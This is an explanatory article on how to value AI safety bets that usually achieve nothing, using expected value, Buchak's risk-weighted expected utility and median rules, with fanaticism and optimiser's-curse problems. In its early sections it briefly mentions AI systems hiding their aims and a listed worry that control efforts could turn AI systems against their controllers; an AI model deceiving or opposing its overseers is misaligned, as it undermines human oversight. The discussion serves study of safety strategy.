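# How to judge AI safety bets that usually do nothing, sometimes do harm and rarely do great good

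## What these bets look like, and how three rules score them

AI safety is the field that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Technical researchers look for ways to make a system reliably pursue what its makers intend (alignment), catch it when it deceives them, and stop people from misusing it. Others work on governance (laws, company policies and international agreements) or donate to politicians who favour such measures. Field-building brings people, money and institutions into AI safety through courses, fellowships and grants to people changing careers.

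Philanthropists pay for much of this. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was for $160 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders who expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders also give through one another. At the small end, BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, has made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, averaging roughly $7,200 each. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a young researcher can now train, find funding and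 publish without ever leaving the field.

### Why most efforts leave no trace

Suppose a small team tries to build a tool that detects when an AI system is hiding its aims. The tool changes the outcome only if it works, a company with a powerful model adopts it, and that company was heading for a disaster that only this tool would prevent. If each of these conditions had a one-in-five chance (figures invented for illustration), all three would hold less than 1% of the time.

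The research group Rethink Priorities built the same logic into its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023. The program compares charitable projects by simulating each one many thousands of times. A project meant to prevent a catastrophe scores zero in simulations where no catastrophe was coming anyway and in those where one happens despite the project.

People in the field say much the same. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, host Rob Wiblin told Karnofsky that for almost all of this work "the overwhelming likelihood is that in the end it doesn't matter". This was his opinion, and he cited no tally of past projects.

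### How safety work can do harm

If the worst a project could do was waste its budget, a small chance of great good would be fairly easy to defend. But many of these efforts are sign-uncertain: they might turn out good or harmful, and nobody can safely rule out either. In June 2026 Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* collected the mechanisms that Schmied takes seriously:

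- Safety research can speed up AI capabilities (what AI systems can do), either directly or through the talent, money and attention it attracts.
- Activists can polarise people against the cause.
- Misleading or feeble work can give companies and the public a false sense of security.
- Badly designed regulation can make things worse, and some governance measures could raise the risk of conflict between great powers.
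- Measures that centralise control over AI raise the risk of authoritarian rule, while measures that spread it out raise the risk of misuse.
- Work that prevents a takeover by AI can make a takeover by some group of humans more likely, and that could be the worse of the two.
- Efforts to control AI systems could set those systems against the people controlling them.
- Future AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case controlling them could itself do great wrong.
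- As the field grows and professionalises, its members may become less honest and less careful in their thinking.

The evidence for these varies a lot. The first has some historical support, since safety concerns contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which went on to push capabilities forward. The worry about hostile AI systems is mostly conjecture so far. Schmied left out other mechanisms he considered implausible, including the idea that stories about AI doom in the training data will teach models to act them out. He gives no frequencies for the mechanisms he lists, and he puts the chance that AI safety has done net good so far at "maybe 60%", though he holds that number loosely.

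*Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on how safety efforts backfire, includes two arguments that a project can do harm even when it achieves its immediate aim. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that some people worried about extinction prefer to have few AI developers, because a small number can coordinate more easily and is easier to regulate. If they get their way and extinction is avoided, a few developers will control a very powerful technology, and Toner thinks such concentration has gone badly in the past. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that executives and officials are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. A researcher who solves that problem therefore brings the release forward, which leaves less time to work on the problems those leaders can't see. On Dai's account, doing the research better would only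 reduce that time further.

Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, about the odds that a project would help rather than harm. Wiblin recalled people talking about 51/49 ten years earlier, and wondered if the odds had improved to something like 60/40. Karnofsky would allow 60/40 for efforts with a modest scope. For efforts to improve the long-run future of humanity, which is what draws many people to AI, he thought the odds were worse than 51/49 and closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive amount. In his example from alignment research, people get excited about a promising technique and drop another approach that would have worked, and then the technique fails. He still called AI safety a great cause to work in, and he has spent years funding it, so he had no obvious motive to understate the odds.

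Funders face this problem with real proposals. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly backs work on extinction risk from AI, set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding advice on grants whose balance of good and harm was being debated. According to Manifund, the fund asked them to give a positive or negative opinion on each of 30 to 35 proposals, or to abstain.

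### Putting numbers on a bet

Comparing rules for valuing such efforts requires an outcome distribution, which is a list of an effort's possible outcomes with the probability and value of each. Rethink Priorities included one in its model as a starting point. Its placeholder values give a very large project against AI misalignment a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is harmful, with the harm 30% as large as the good would have been.

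All of these inputs are assumptions that users can change, rather than findings. The model's developers wrote that its defaults "should be taken lightly". The inputs can vary widely even within one organisation. A companion report by Rethink Priorities (2023) gives twelve scenarios for projects that reduce extinction risk, in which the chance of any effect is either 20% or 90%, the chance that an effect is good is either 55% or 90%, and the harm ranges from a tenth of the size of the good to just as large.

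The placeholder does capture the shape of the bet. The distribution is skewed, with a few rare outcomes far larger than the usual one, so the average lies far from the median. The skew also makes the average hard to estimate. When Rethink Priorities did runs of 150,000 simulations of projects like this and allowed for a long human future, the average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, depending on which rare, enormous outcomes turned up. It stabilized only after billions of simulations.

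A rounded version of the placeholder is easier to carry around. Call it the example bet:

- a 97% chance of no effect (0)
- a 2% chance of great good (+100)
- a 1% chance of harm (−30)

The numbers on the right are utilities. A utility measures how good an outcome is to the person deciding, and here it equals the amount of good done. The units are arbitrary, and doing nothing scores 0.

Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, and people call it expected value where, as here, utility equals the amount of good done. For the example bet:

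(0.97 × 0) + (0.02 × 100) + (0.01 × −30) = 2 − 0.3 = +1.7

That beats doing nothing, so someone who follows this rule takes the bet. The +1.7 is an average over the possible outcomes, none of which is itself +1.7, and nearly all of it comes from the 2% chance of success. Rethink Priorities makes the general point that the option with the highest expected value can be unlikely to succeed, because a large enough payoff makes up for any fall in its probability.

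Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lets a cautious person give better outcomes less weight than their probabilities alone would. A risk function, r(p), determines how much less by converting the probability of doing at least this well into a weight. With r(p) = p², a risk-averse choice, the example bet scores about −0.56, so someone who follows this rule turns it down. The score is negative because the 2% chance of great good now counts for almost nothing, while the 1% chance of harm counts for nearly twice as much as before. The section on giving bad outcomes extra weight explains the formula.

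The last rule judges a bet by a quantile, which is the value that an outcome stays at or below with a given probability. The median is the 50% quantile. If the example bet's outcomes are ordered from worst to best, harm takes up the first 1%, no effect the next 97%, and great good the last 2%. The halfway point falls within the no-effect outcomes, so the median is 0, the same as for doing nothing. Someone who judges by the median therefore has no reason to prefer either the bet or doing nothing.

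Rounding the placeholder didn't create this disagreement. With the original figures, and the good outcome again set at +100, the scores barely move:

| Rule | Example bet | Placeholder before rounding | Choice between the bet and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +1.7 | +1.65 | Take the bet |
| REU with r(p) = p² | −0.56 | −0.45 | Do nothing |
| Median | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

Karnofsky's odds would change the sizes of the scores much more. The example bet is generous by his standards, since it makes good twice as likely as harm and keeps the harm fairly small, whereas the failures he described to 80,000 Hours could do as much harm as a success would do good. Suppose the chance of no effect stays at 97%, good and harm split the other 3% at 51/49, and the harm is as large as the good (−100). Expected value then falls from +1.7 to +0.06, REU falls to about −2.9, and the median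 stays at 0. The three verdicts don't change, but a slight error in the odds would make the expected value negative.

People can agree on every number in a bet like this and still disagree about whether to fund it, because three respectable rules lead to yes, no and indifference for the same project. That leaves open which rule someone with money or a career to devote to AI safety should follow. Rethink Priorities, which launched a fund in 2026 that divides donations among several causes, chose not to adopt a single attitude to risk. Its newer model scores each candidate under eight risk profiles, ranging from plain expected value to heavy extra weight on avoiding harm. It then combines the results across fourteen sets of moral and empirical views, and someone still has to decide how much credence to give each set.

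## The case for maximising expected value

People who maximise expected value would fund the example bet even though they think it will probably achieve nothing. They hold that a 2% chance of great good is worth 2% as much as the good itself, and that anyone who values it less should explain why. They argue for this partly from axioms about consistent preferences and partly from what the people affected would want.

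### From axioms to averages

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. A lottery is any option with known outcomes and probabilities, so the example bet is one. The textbook chapter *Why MEU?* names five conditions, which in words come to this:

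- Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Reduction: only the final odds matter, so a lottery that pays out in tickets for another lottery is worth the same as a single draw with the same overall chances.
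- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A (and otherwise C) is at least as good as the same chance of B (and otherwise C).

The argument depends mostly on the independence axiom. Suppose a donor is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 3/13 chance of great good (+100) and a 10/13 chance of harm (−30). The continuity axiom guarantees that some odds would make the donor indifferent, and these odds fit the utilities in the example bet because the gamble averages 0.

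Now take the example bet, with its 97% chance of no effect. Independence lets the donor swap "no effect" for the gamble she considers equally good, without changing what the bet is worth to her. After the swap only great good and harm remain, and Reduction lets her add up the chances of great good:

0.02 + (0.97 × 3/13) ≈ 0.244

She values doing nothing the same as a 3/13 chance (about 23.1%) of great good, with harm otherwise. The bet is equivalent to a 24.4% chance, which is higher, so she has to take it. On the scale from −30 to +100, a 24.4% chance of great good averages +1.7, the same expected utility as before. The same swap works for any list of outcomes, which is why the axioms lead to a probability-weighted average rather than some other formula.

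But the donor chose the 3/13 herself. Someone who dreads doing harm might want a 70% chance of great good before she would give up the safety of doing nothing. For her, the bet has an expected utility of 0.02 + (0.97 × 0.7) = 0.699, slightly less than the 0.7 for doing nothing, so she can turn it down without violating any axiom. Decision theorists today usually interpret utility as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and preferences can differ. Getting from expected utility to expected value also requires assuming that utility rises linearly with the good done.

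The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can end up paying for nothing. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C, pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back, which leaves her where she began but three pence poorer. *Why MEU?* points out a flaw in this "money pump": a person who sees the whole sequence coming would stop after the first trade. But a cleverer sequence of offers still leads her to pay a penny to end up with A when she could have kept A for free. Almost any violation of the axioms can lead to a similar avoidable loss. Independence remains the most disputed of the five axioms, and the one Buchak gives up.

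### Expecting to fail

The arguments for making utility proportional to the good done are more concrete. In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian compare saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second option has ten times the expected value but a 99% chance of saving nobody.

Carlsmith and Balasubramanian ask what the people in danger would want. Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The first option gives each person a 0.1% chance of survival and the second gives each a 1% chance, so they would all want the rescuer to gamble. If everyone knew in advance who the one survivor would be, that person would object. They reply that it shouldn't matter who gets saved, so giving one person all of the chances can't be morally better than sharing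 them out equally.

The example bet passes the same test if its units are lives. Suppose a thousand people face some danger from AI, and the bet has a 2% chance of saving 100 of them and a 1% chance of killing 30 who would otherwise have lived, with both groups determined at random. Each person's chance of survival rises by 0.2 percentage points and falls by 0.03, so all thousand would vote for the bet. But this unanimity depends on the same people standing to gain and to lose. A project that endangers people alive today for the sake of people born in a thousand years wouldn't get unanimous support.

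Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also argue for taking long odds by breaking them into a series of gambles at shorter odds. Most people would give up saving one life for certain to flip a coin for five. If they then held a ticket that would save five lives, they would trade it for a coin flip to save fifteen. Together, those choices amount to trading one certain life for a 25% chance of saving fifteen, even though that gamble usually saves nobody. Adding more flips in the same way leads to the 1% chance of saving a thousand.

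Karnofsky applied this argument to grantmaking in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, written while he led Open Philanthropy. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where most investments fail and a few enormous successes make nearly all the money. He was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure, as long as the expected value was high enough. His examples of hits included Katharine McCormick's funding of research on the contraceptive pill and the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the Green Revolution in agriculture. He argued that a funder who insists on strong evidence and expert agreement for every grant will miss projects like these.

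A funder with a hundred equal grants to make could fund safe projects worth +1 each, for a total of +100. A hundred of the example bets would total +170 on average, with about two great successes, one harmful failure and 97 grants that do nothing. If the funder rejected projects because they would probably fail, it would do 70 units less good on average.

Karnofsky picked his examples with hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often hits happen. The comparison with venture capital is also flawed, because an investor can't lose more than the stake, whereas a safety project can do far more damage than its budget is worth. Hits-based giving still makes sense for projects that can backfire, but funders have to look as hard for rare harms as for rare successes.

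### When tiny chances take over

The chain of coin flips has no natural stopping point. If a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is better than saving one for certain, more flips lead to preferring a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions, and then even smaller chances. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives the example of a donor with $2,000. The donor could spend it on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might allow blissful lives to continue indefinitely in the far future. Even if the gift had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, someone who maximises expected value would fund the research if enough blissful lives were at stake.

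Maximising expected value can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism. In Wilkinson's definition, a fanatic holds that for any chance, however tiny, and any certain benefit, however large, some finite prize is big enough to make the tiny chance of winning it better than the certain benefit. Many people take this as proof that expected value reasoning is flawed. Wilkinson also finds fanaticism counterintuitive, but he notes that intuitions about small probabilities are often unreliable. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

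The harder problem is deciding when to stop accepting longer odds for larger prizes. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies almost at once.

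She has three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles involves at least one of them:

- She can accept every swap, which they call recklessness. It is close to Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- She can refuse at some point, and hold that no prize of any size would make up for a slightly lower chance. They call this timidity.
- She can say that each ticket beats the one before but the last doesn't beat the first, and so give up transitivity.

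Timidity conflicts with obvious judgments about particular cases, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a timid person has a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and thinks that no number of lives at 9.9% could be better. She is then offered a change that raises the prize to 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins a fault cuts it to 999. That is obviously an improvement. Raising the prize to 100,000 lives, with 998 saved if there is a fault, is another. After a thousand such changes, a fault means that nobody is saved, and she has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people. If each change made the raffle better, the final raffle is better than the original, which contradicts her view.

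Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose someone would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize. If she would give up ten certain lives for such a chance, her choice changes when both sides of the trade are multiplied by a hundred, because she refuses to give up 1,000 lives for the same chance of a prize a hundred times larger. If instead she wouldn't give up any certain benefit, however small, the probability of the prize can be raised from one in a million to certainty in steps as small as anyone likes. At some point she must think that a single step matters more than any difference in the size of the prize.

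Someone who wants to avoid long shots also faces a problem about the past. If the value of a gamble depends on how much good the world contains in total, she might need to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding where to donate today. She can avoid that by insisting that a fixed amount of good in the past never changes how she ranks her options. But Wilkinson proves that, even then, certain kinds of uncertainty about how much good ancient Egypt contained can oblige her to choose the long shot she wanted to avoid.

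Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that recklessness also has serious problems. A reckless person will consider some gambles better than every one of their possible outcomes, which is hard to make sense of. She will also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to a guaranteed finite payoff of any size.

Nobody needs to be a fanatic to take the example bet's 2% chance of success seriously. But the fanaticism objection carries real weight for someone giving a few thousand dollars in the hope of saving all future generations, because the chance that their gift decides the outcome is far smaller.

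### Putting a ceiling on utility

The tidiest way to avoid fanaticism is to keep all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but put a ceiling on utility, so that beyond some point extra good adds less and less utility. If the ceiling is 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of anything is worth at most 0.001, so a sure gain of 0.002 is better.

A ceiling on value leads to some odd choices when outcomes come close to it. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life would take a person almost to the ceiling, and then offer her a choice between two coin tosses. With option A, heads brings those ten billion years and tails brings an hour of misery. With option B, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years and tails brings two hours of misery. The additional years are worth almost nothing so close to the ceiling, so she picks A to avoid the second hour of misery. This happens even though the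 probabilities are an ordinary 50%. A matching floor under bad outcomes would be worse, because once enough people were suffering, the suffering of trillions more would hardly count.

A ceiling on value doesn't get rid of long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of its happy past are forged. If the records are genuine, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if they are forged, helping even a few people adds a lot. A donor there might therefore prefer a policy that helps a few people only if the records are forged to one that helps everyone alive only if they are genuine.

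Whether the example bet is worth taking depends on how far the ceiling lowers the value of great good. If the harm stays at −30, the bet is worth taking until the utility of great good falls from 100 to 15. Without a ceiling, giving bad outcomes extra weight, as Buchak does, wouldn't stop fanaticism either. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, but a large enough prize would still justify the bet.

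### Estimates that rest on rare events

Even someone untroubled by fanaticism has to estimate the numbers. If the example bet's true chance of success is 0.2% instead of 2%, the calculation becomes (0.002 × 100) − (0.01 × 30), and the expected value drops from +1.7 to −0.1. The bet breaks even at a 0.3% chance of success.

A funder would need a long track record to tell these figures apart. The chance of backing fifty such projects and seeing no great success is 36% if the success rate is 2%, and 90% if it is 0.2%. Fifty failures should therefore make the funder somewhat more pessimistic, but they come nowhere near settling which rate is right, and whether the expected value is positive or negative depends on that rate. This also assumes the funder would recognise a success, which is hard when success means that a disaster didn't happen.

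Choosing between projects adds another error. Suppose a funder scores ten proposals, each truly worth +1, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The highest score will average about +4.1, so a funder who picks that proposal will expect about +4.1 and get +1, even though the scoring was unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. The effect is largest where estimates are noisiest, because noisy estimates are the most likely to rank highest.

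The standard correction pulls each estimate towards the value of a typical project, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable:

corrected value = typical value + weight × (estimate − typical value)

The weight is the variance of the projects' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose that true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the funder is comparing a speculative project with a better-understood one:

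| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | +1.7 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.34 |
| Better understood | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.80 |

The correction reverses the ranking, but people who maximise expected value can accept that, because the corrected figure is the expected value once the funder accounts for how unreliable the estimate was. However, the formula assumes that both true values and errors follow bell curves. In a field where a few projects are worth a hundred times the rest, it would shrink the estimates for the very successful projects along with those for the failures. To do better, the funder needs to know how common such successes are, and couldn't learn that from the fifty failed projects.

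### When there may be no average

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises the stranger problem that the expected value of the future may not exist. He starts with a known puzzle, the Pasadena game, which pays +2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, +8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with ever larger gains and losses at ever longer odds. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the infinite series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The total depends on the order in which the terms are added, and the right order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value.

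Wilkinson thinks the expected value of the real future could be undefined. In his model, life spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe cuts them off from one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, and life in them could be good or miserable. Enormous totals of value are unlikely, but their probability falls so slowly as they grow that good outcomes add an infinite amount to the average and bad ones subtract an infinite amount, which leaves the average undefined. The average in Rethink Priorities' simulations of its projects settled down after billions of runs, but in Wilkinson's model it would never settle.

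If we give the model any probability above zero, the future as a whole has no expected value. Someone who ranks options only by expected value then can't compare any two of them, not even two breakfast cereals with identical prospects. They could avoid this problem by being certain that the universe can only ever hold a limited amount of value, but Wilkinson doubts that our evidence justifies such certainty.

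He considers two repairs. One is to use a risk-sensitive utility function that flattens out for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. He prefers the other, which adds up value from the median outcome towards the best and worst extremes at the same pace. This matches ordinary expected value wherever that exists and assigns a perfectly balanced future a value of zero. However, it violates independence, the axiom used to derive the average.

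The repair also makes the long-run future matter more than everything else. If that future is expected to be good on balance, even a slight increase in the chance that humanity survives to see it outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now, and even a slight decrease is worse than any finite loss. Someone who accepts this should judge a safety project first by whether it makes a good long-run future more or less likely. Karnofsky put the odds on that question at "50+ε%".

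## The case for giving bad outcomes extra weight

Expected utility gives a 1% chance the same weight whether it leads to the best outcome or the worst. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that a rational person can weight the two differently. She imagines a student choosing between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure at either is worth 0. Music school has slightly higher expected utility (1 against 0.99), but it usually ends in failure, and the student has only one life. Even if she knows all the values and probabilities, she still has to decide how readily to give up a good chance of a decent career for a small chance of a wonderful one, and Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ on that.

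### How the formula works

To calculate risk-weighted expected utility (REU), put the outcomes in order from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. Then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by r(probability of doing at least that well):

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ is that of the second worst, and P₂ is the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or a better one. The risk function r has to give an impossible benefit no weight and a certain one full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. It also can't fall as the probability rises. With r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's function, such as r(p) = p², shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones.

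The example bet has a 99% chance of turning out no worse than "no effect" and a 2% chance of great good. With r(p) = p²:

−30 + (0.99² × 30) + (0.02² × 100) = −30 + 29.403 + 0.04 ≈ −0.56

The chance of great good adds only 0.04 to this score, compared with 2 to the expected value. The chance of harm subtracts about 0.6 instead of 0.3. The score would rise to zero if great good were worth about 1,490 instead of 100, or if the chance of harm fell from 1% to about 0.07%.

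There is an easier way to picture r(p) = p². Imagine running the bet twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. The chance that both runs do at least as well as some outcome is p × p, so the REU is the average of the worse result. For the example bet, there is a 1.99% chance that at least one run does harm and a 0.04% chance that both do great good:

(0.0199 × −30) + (0.0004 × 100) ≈ −0.56

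Raising the power k makes the person more cautious. The table shows how the example bet scores with r(p) = p^k for several values of k. To illustrate each level of caution, it also shows the guaranteed amount that a person would value as much as a coin toss for 100 or nothing.

| k | Certain amount as good as the coin toss | REU of the example bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 50 | +1.7 |
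| 1.2 | 44 | +0.55 |
| 1.4 | 38 | about 0 |
| 2 | 25 | −0.56 |
| 2.5 | 18 | −0.74 |

The bet breaks even near k = 1.4, so fairly mild caution is enough to reject it. Buchak suggests, speculatively, that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, which is roughly k = 2.5. She considers it unreasonable to look only at the worst outcome, because that ignores the possible gains.

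REU doesn't penalise a project just for being likely to fail. Without its 1% chance of harm, the example bet would score +0.04 with r(p) = p², still better than doing nothing. But a funder using that rule would prefer a project certain to achieve +0.05, so she would make few of the long-shot grants Karnofsky recommends.

### Why diminishing utility isn't enough

Maximizing expected utility can also lead to caution if each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two kinds of caution with an example about coffee. One person can't tolerate more than a single cup. Another enjoys every cup equally but hates to risk having none. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss for two or none, but only the first would get less from a second cup. Someone giving to AI safety may be like the second person. She may think the thousandth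 life saved matters as much as the first and still give extra weight to the chance of doing harm.

Diminishing utility also explains everyday caution about money poorly. According to the encyclopedia, the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if an expected utility maximiser would turn down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 whatever her wealth, she must also turn down one to lose $1,000 or win any amount, however large.

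The best-known case against expected utility comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. He asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D, in a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

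Most people prefer B to A and C to D, but no utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing is worth 0, B has higher expected utility than A only if an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and C has higher expected utility than D only if the 11% chance is worth less. Together the two preferences violate the independence axiom, because the options within each pair differ only on tickets 90 to 100, and on those tickets both pairs offer the same choice.

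REU allows both choices. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. With r(p) = p², A scores 0.990 and B scores 1, while C scores 0.020 and D scores 0.012. Choosing A over B would mean giving up a certain $1 million, but neither C nor D guarantees any money.

Experiments like this show what people choose, and people often choose badly. Some defenders of expected utility accept the Allais choices and make them consistent with the theory by describing the outcomes differently. They say that winning nothing with A means "$0 and regret", because the person could have had a certain million. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people can redescribe outcomes freely, the theory's rules become trivial.

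### Choosing for other people

The student takes a risk with her own life, but people who fund AI safety projects take risks on behalf of others. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) considers whether someone in that position may use any rational attitude to risk, must use one specific attitude, or should defer to the people affected. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) argues that we should use the other person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

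Suppose an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. People can reasonably choose either for themselves. But unless a pulled muscle were very unlikely, Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance, because he could fairly object to a risk he might not have taken. For a matter of taste, though, such as which ice cream to buy him, it's enough to know that most people like chocolate.

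On this view, someone who suffers from a risk we took can blame us, but someone who missed out because we were careful can't. Buchak admits she doesn't know why, and relies on cases such as a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain such intuitions better. It would also explain why giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash seems fine, even if the recipient might dislike risk. Which explanation is right matters little for the example bet, because its bad outcome would harm people who never consented.

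Buchak applies her principle to future generations, whose attitudes to risk we don't know. In her simplified climate example, unrestricted emissions have a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and are worth +500 to them if there is no disaster. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1%, but is worth 0 if there is no disaster. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility (−25 against −100), but limiting emissions has the higher REU when r(p) = p² (about −199 against −524).

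Giving bad outcomes extra weight supports the safety measure here but counts against the example bet, because the climate figures include the disaster that may happen anyway, while the example bet counts only the difference the project makes. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for another person with the problem of sharing benefits and burdens among people. Her 2017 paper had already applied the REU formula to that problem, with people in place of possible outcomes, so that the interests of the worst off count for more.

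### When caution favours extinction

Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to ensure humanity has a long future and to improve the lives in it, usually because they think such work has the highest expected value. Pettigrew (2024), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts for the sake of argument their view of which futures are good, but replaces expected utility with a rule that gives worse outcomes more weight. He shows that such a rule sometimes recommends hastening human extinction.

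The argument treats humanity's survival as a gamble. The future might be long and happy, middling, or long and miserable, and preventing extinction makes both of the long futures more likely. Suppose survival brings a 1% chance of a happy future worth +100 and a 0.01% chance of a miserable one worth −100 (figures invented for illustration). Otherwise the future is middling, and worth so little compared with the extremes that it counts as 0, as extinction does. The expected value of survival is +0.99. With r(p) = p²:

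−100 + (0.9999² × 100) + (0.01² × 100) ≈ −0.01

With extra weight on bad outcomes, survival can score below extinction, even though a happy future is a hundred times as likely as a miserable one. The same weighting makes the example bet score below doing nothing.

Even donors who aren't risk-averse may need to give bad outcomes extra weight. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain that Pettigrew thinks we should combine the risk attitudes of everyone our choice affects and give more weight to the cautious ones. On this view, if many future people would be risk-averse, donors would have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

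Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermists, not as advice. He expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the longtermist's ethics or view of what makes a future good, but he takes no position. Readers could also conclude that the risk-averse rule is wrong.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting other people's attitudes to risk doesn't lead to Pettigrew's conclusion. His 2022 working paper with the same title gives a simple case. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Their total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 either way, so a rule that applies the risk function to the total recommends the toss. But if both use r(p) = p², each values the toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would refuse it. Overruling both seems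 a strange way to respect their attitudes. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, finds a related fault in Buchak's approach when it is applied to groups facing uncertain prospects. It can override unanimous preferences and recommend choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

Mogensen thinks that to respect people's attitudes to risk, we should first work out what a gamble is worth to each person and then combine the results. Pettigrew's argument instead applies the risk function to total welfare. Switching to Mogensen's method wouldn't save the argument, because that method doesn't work when we don't know who will exist. In his view, a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so a gamble that might prevent her existence has no defined overall value for her. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid this problem, but it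 would leave out most of what matters to longtermists.

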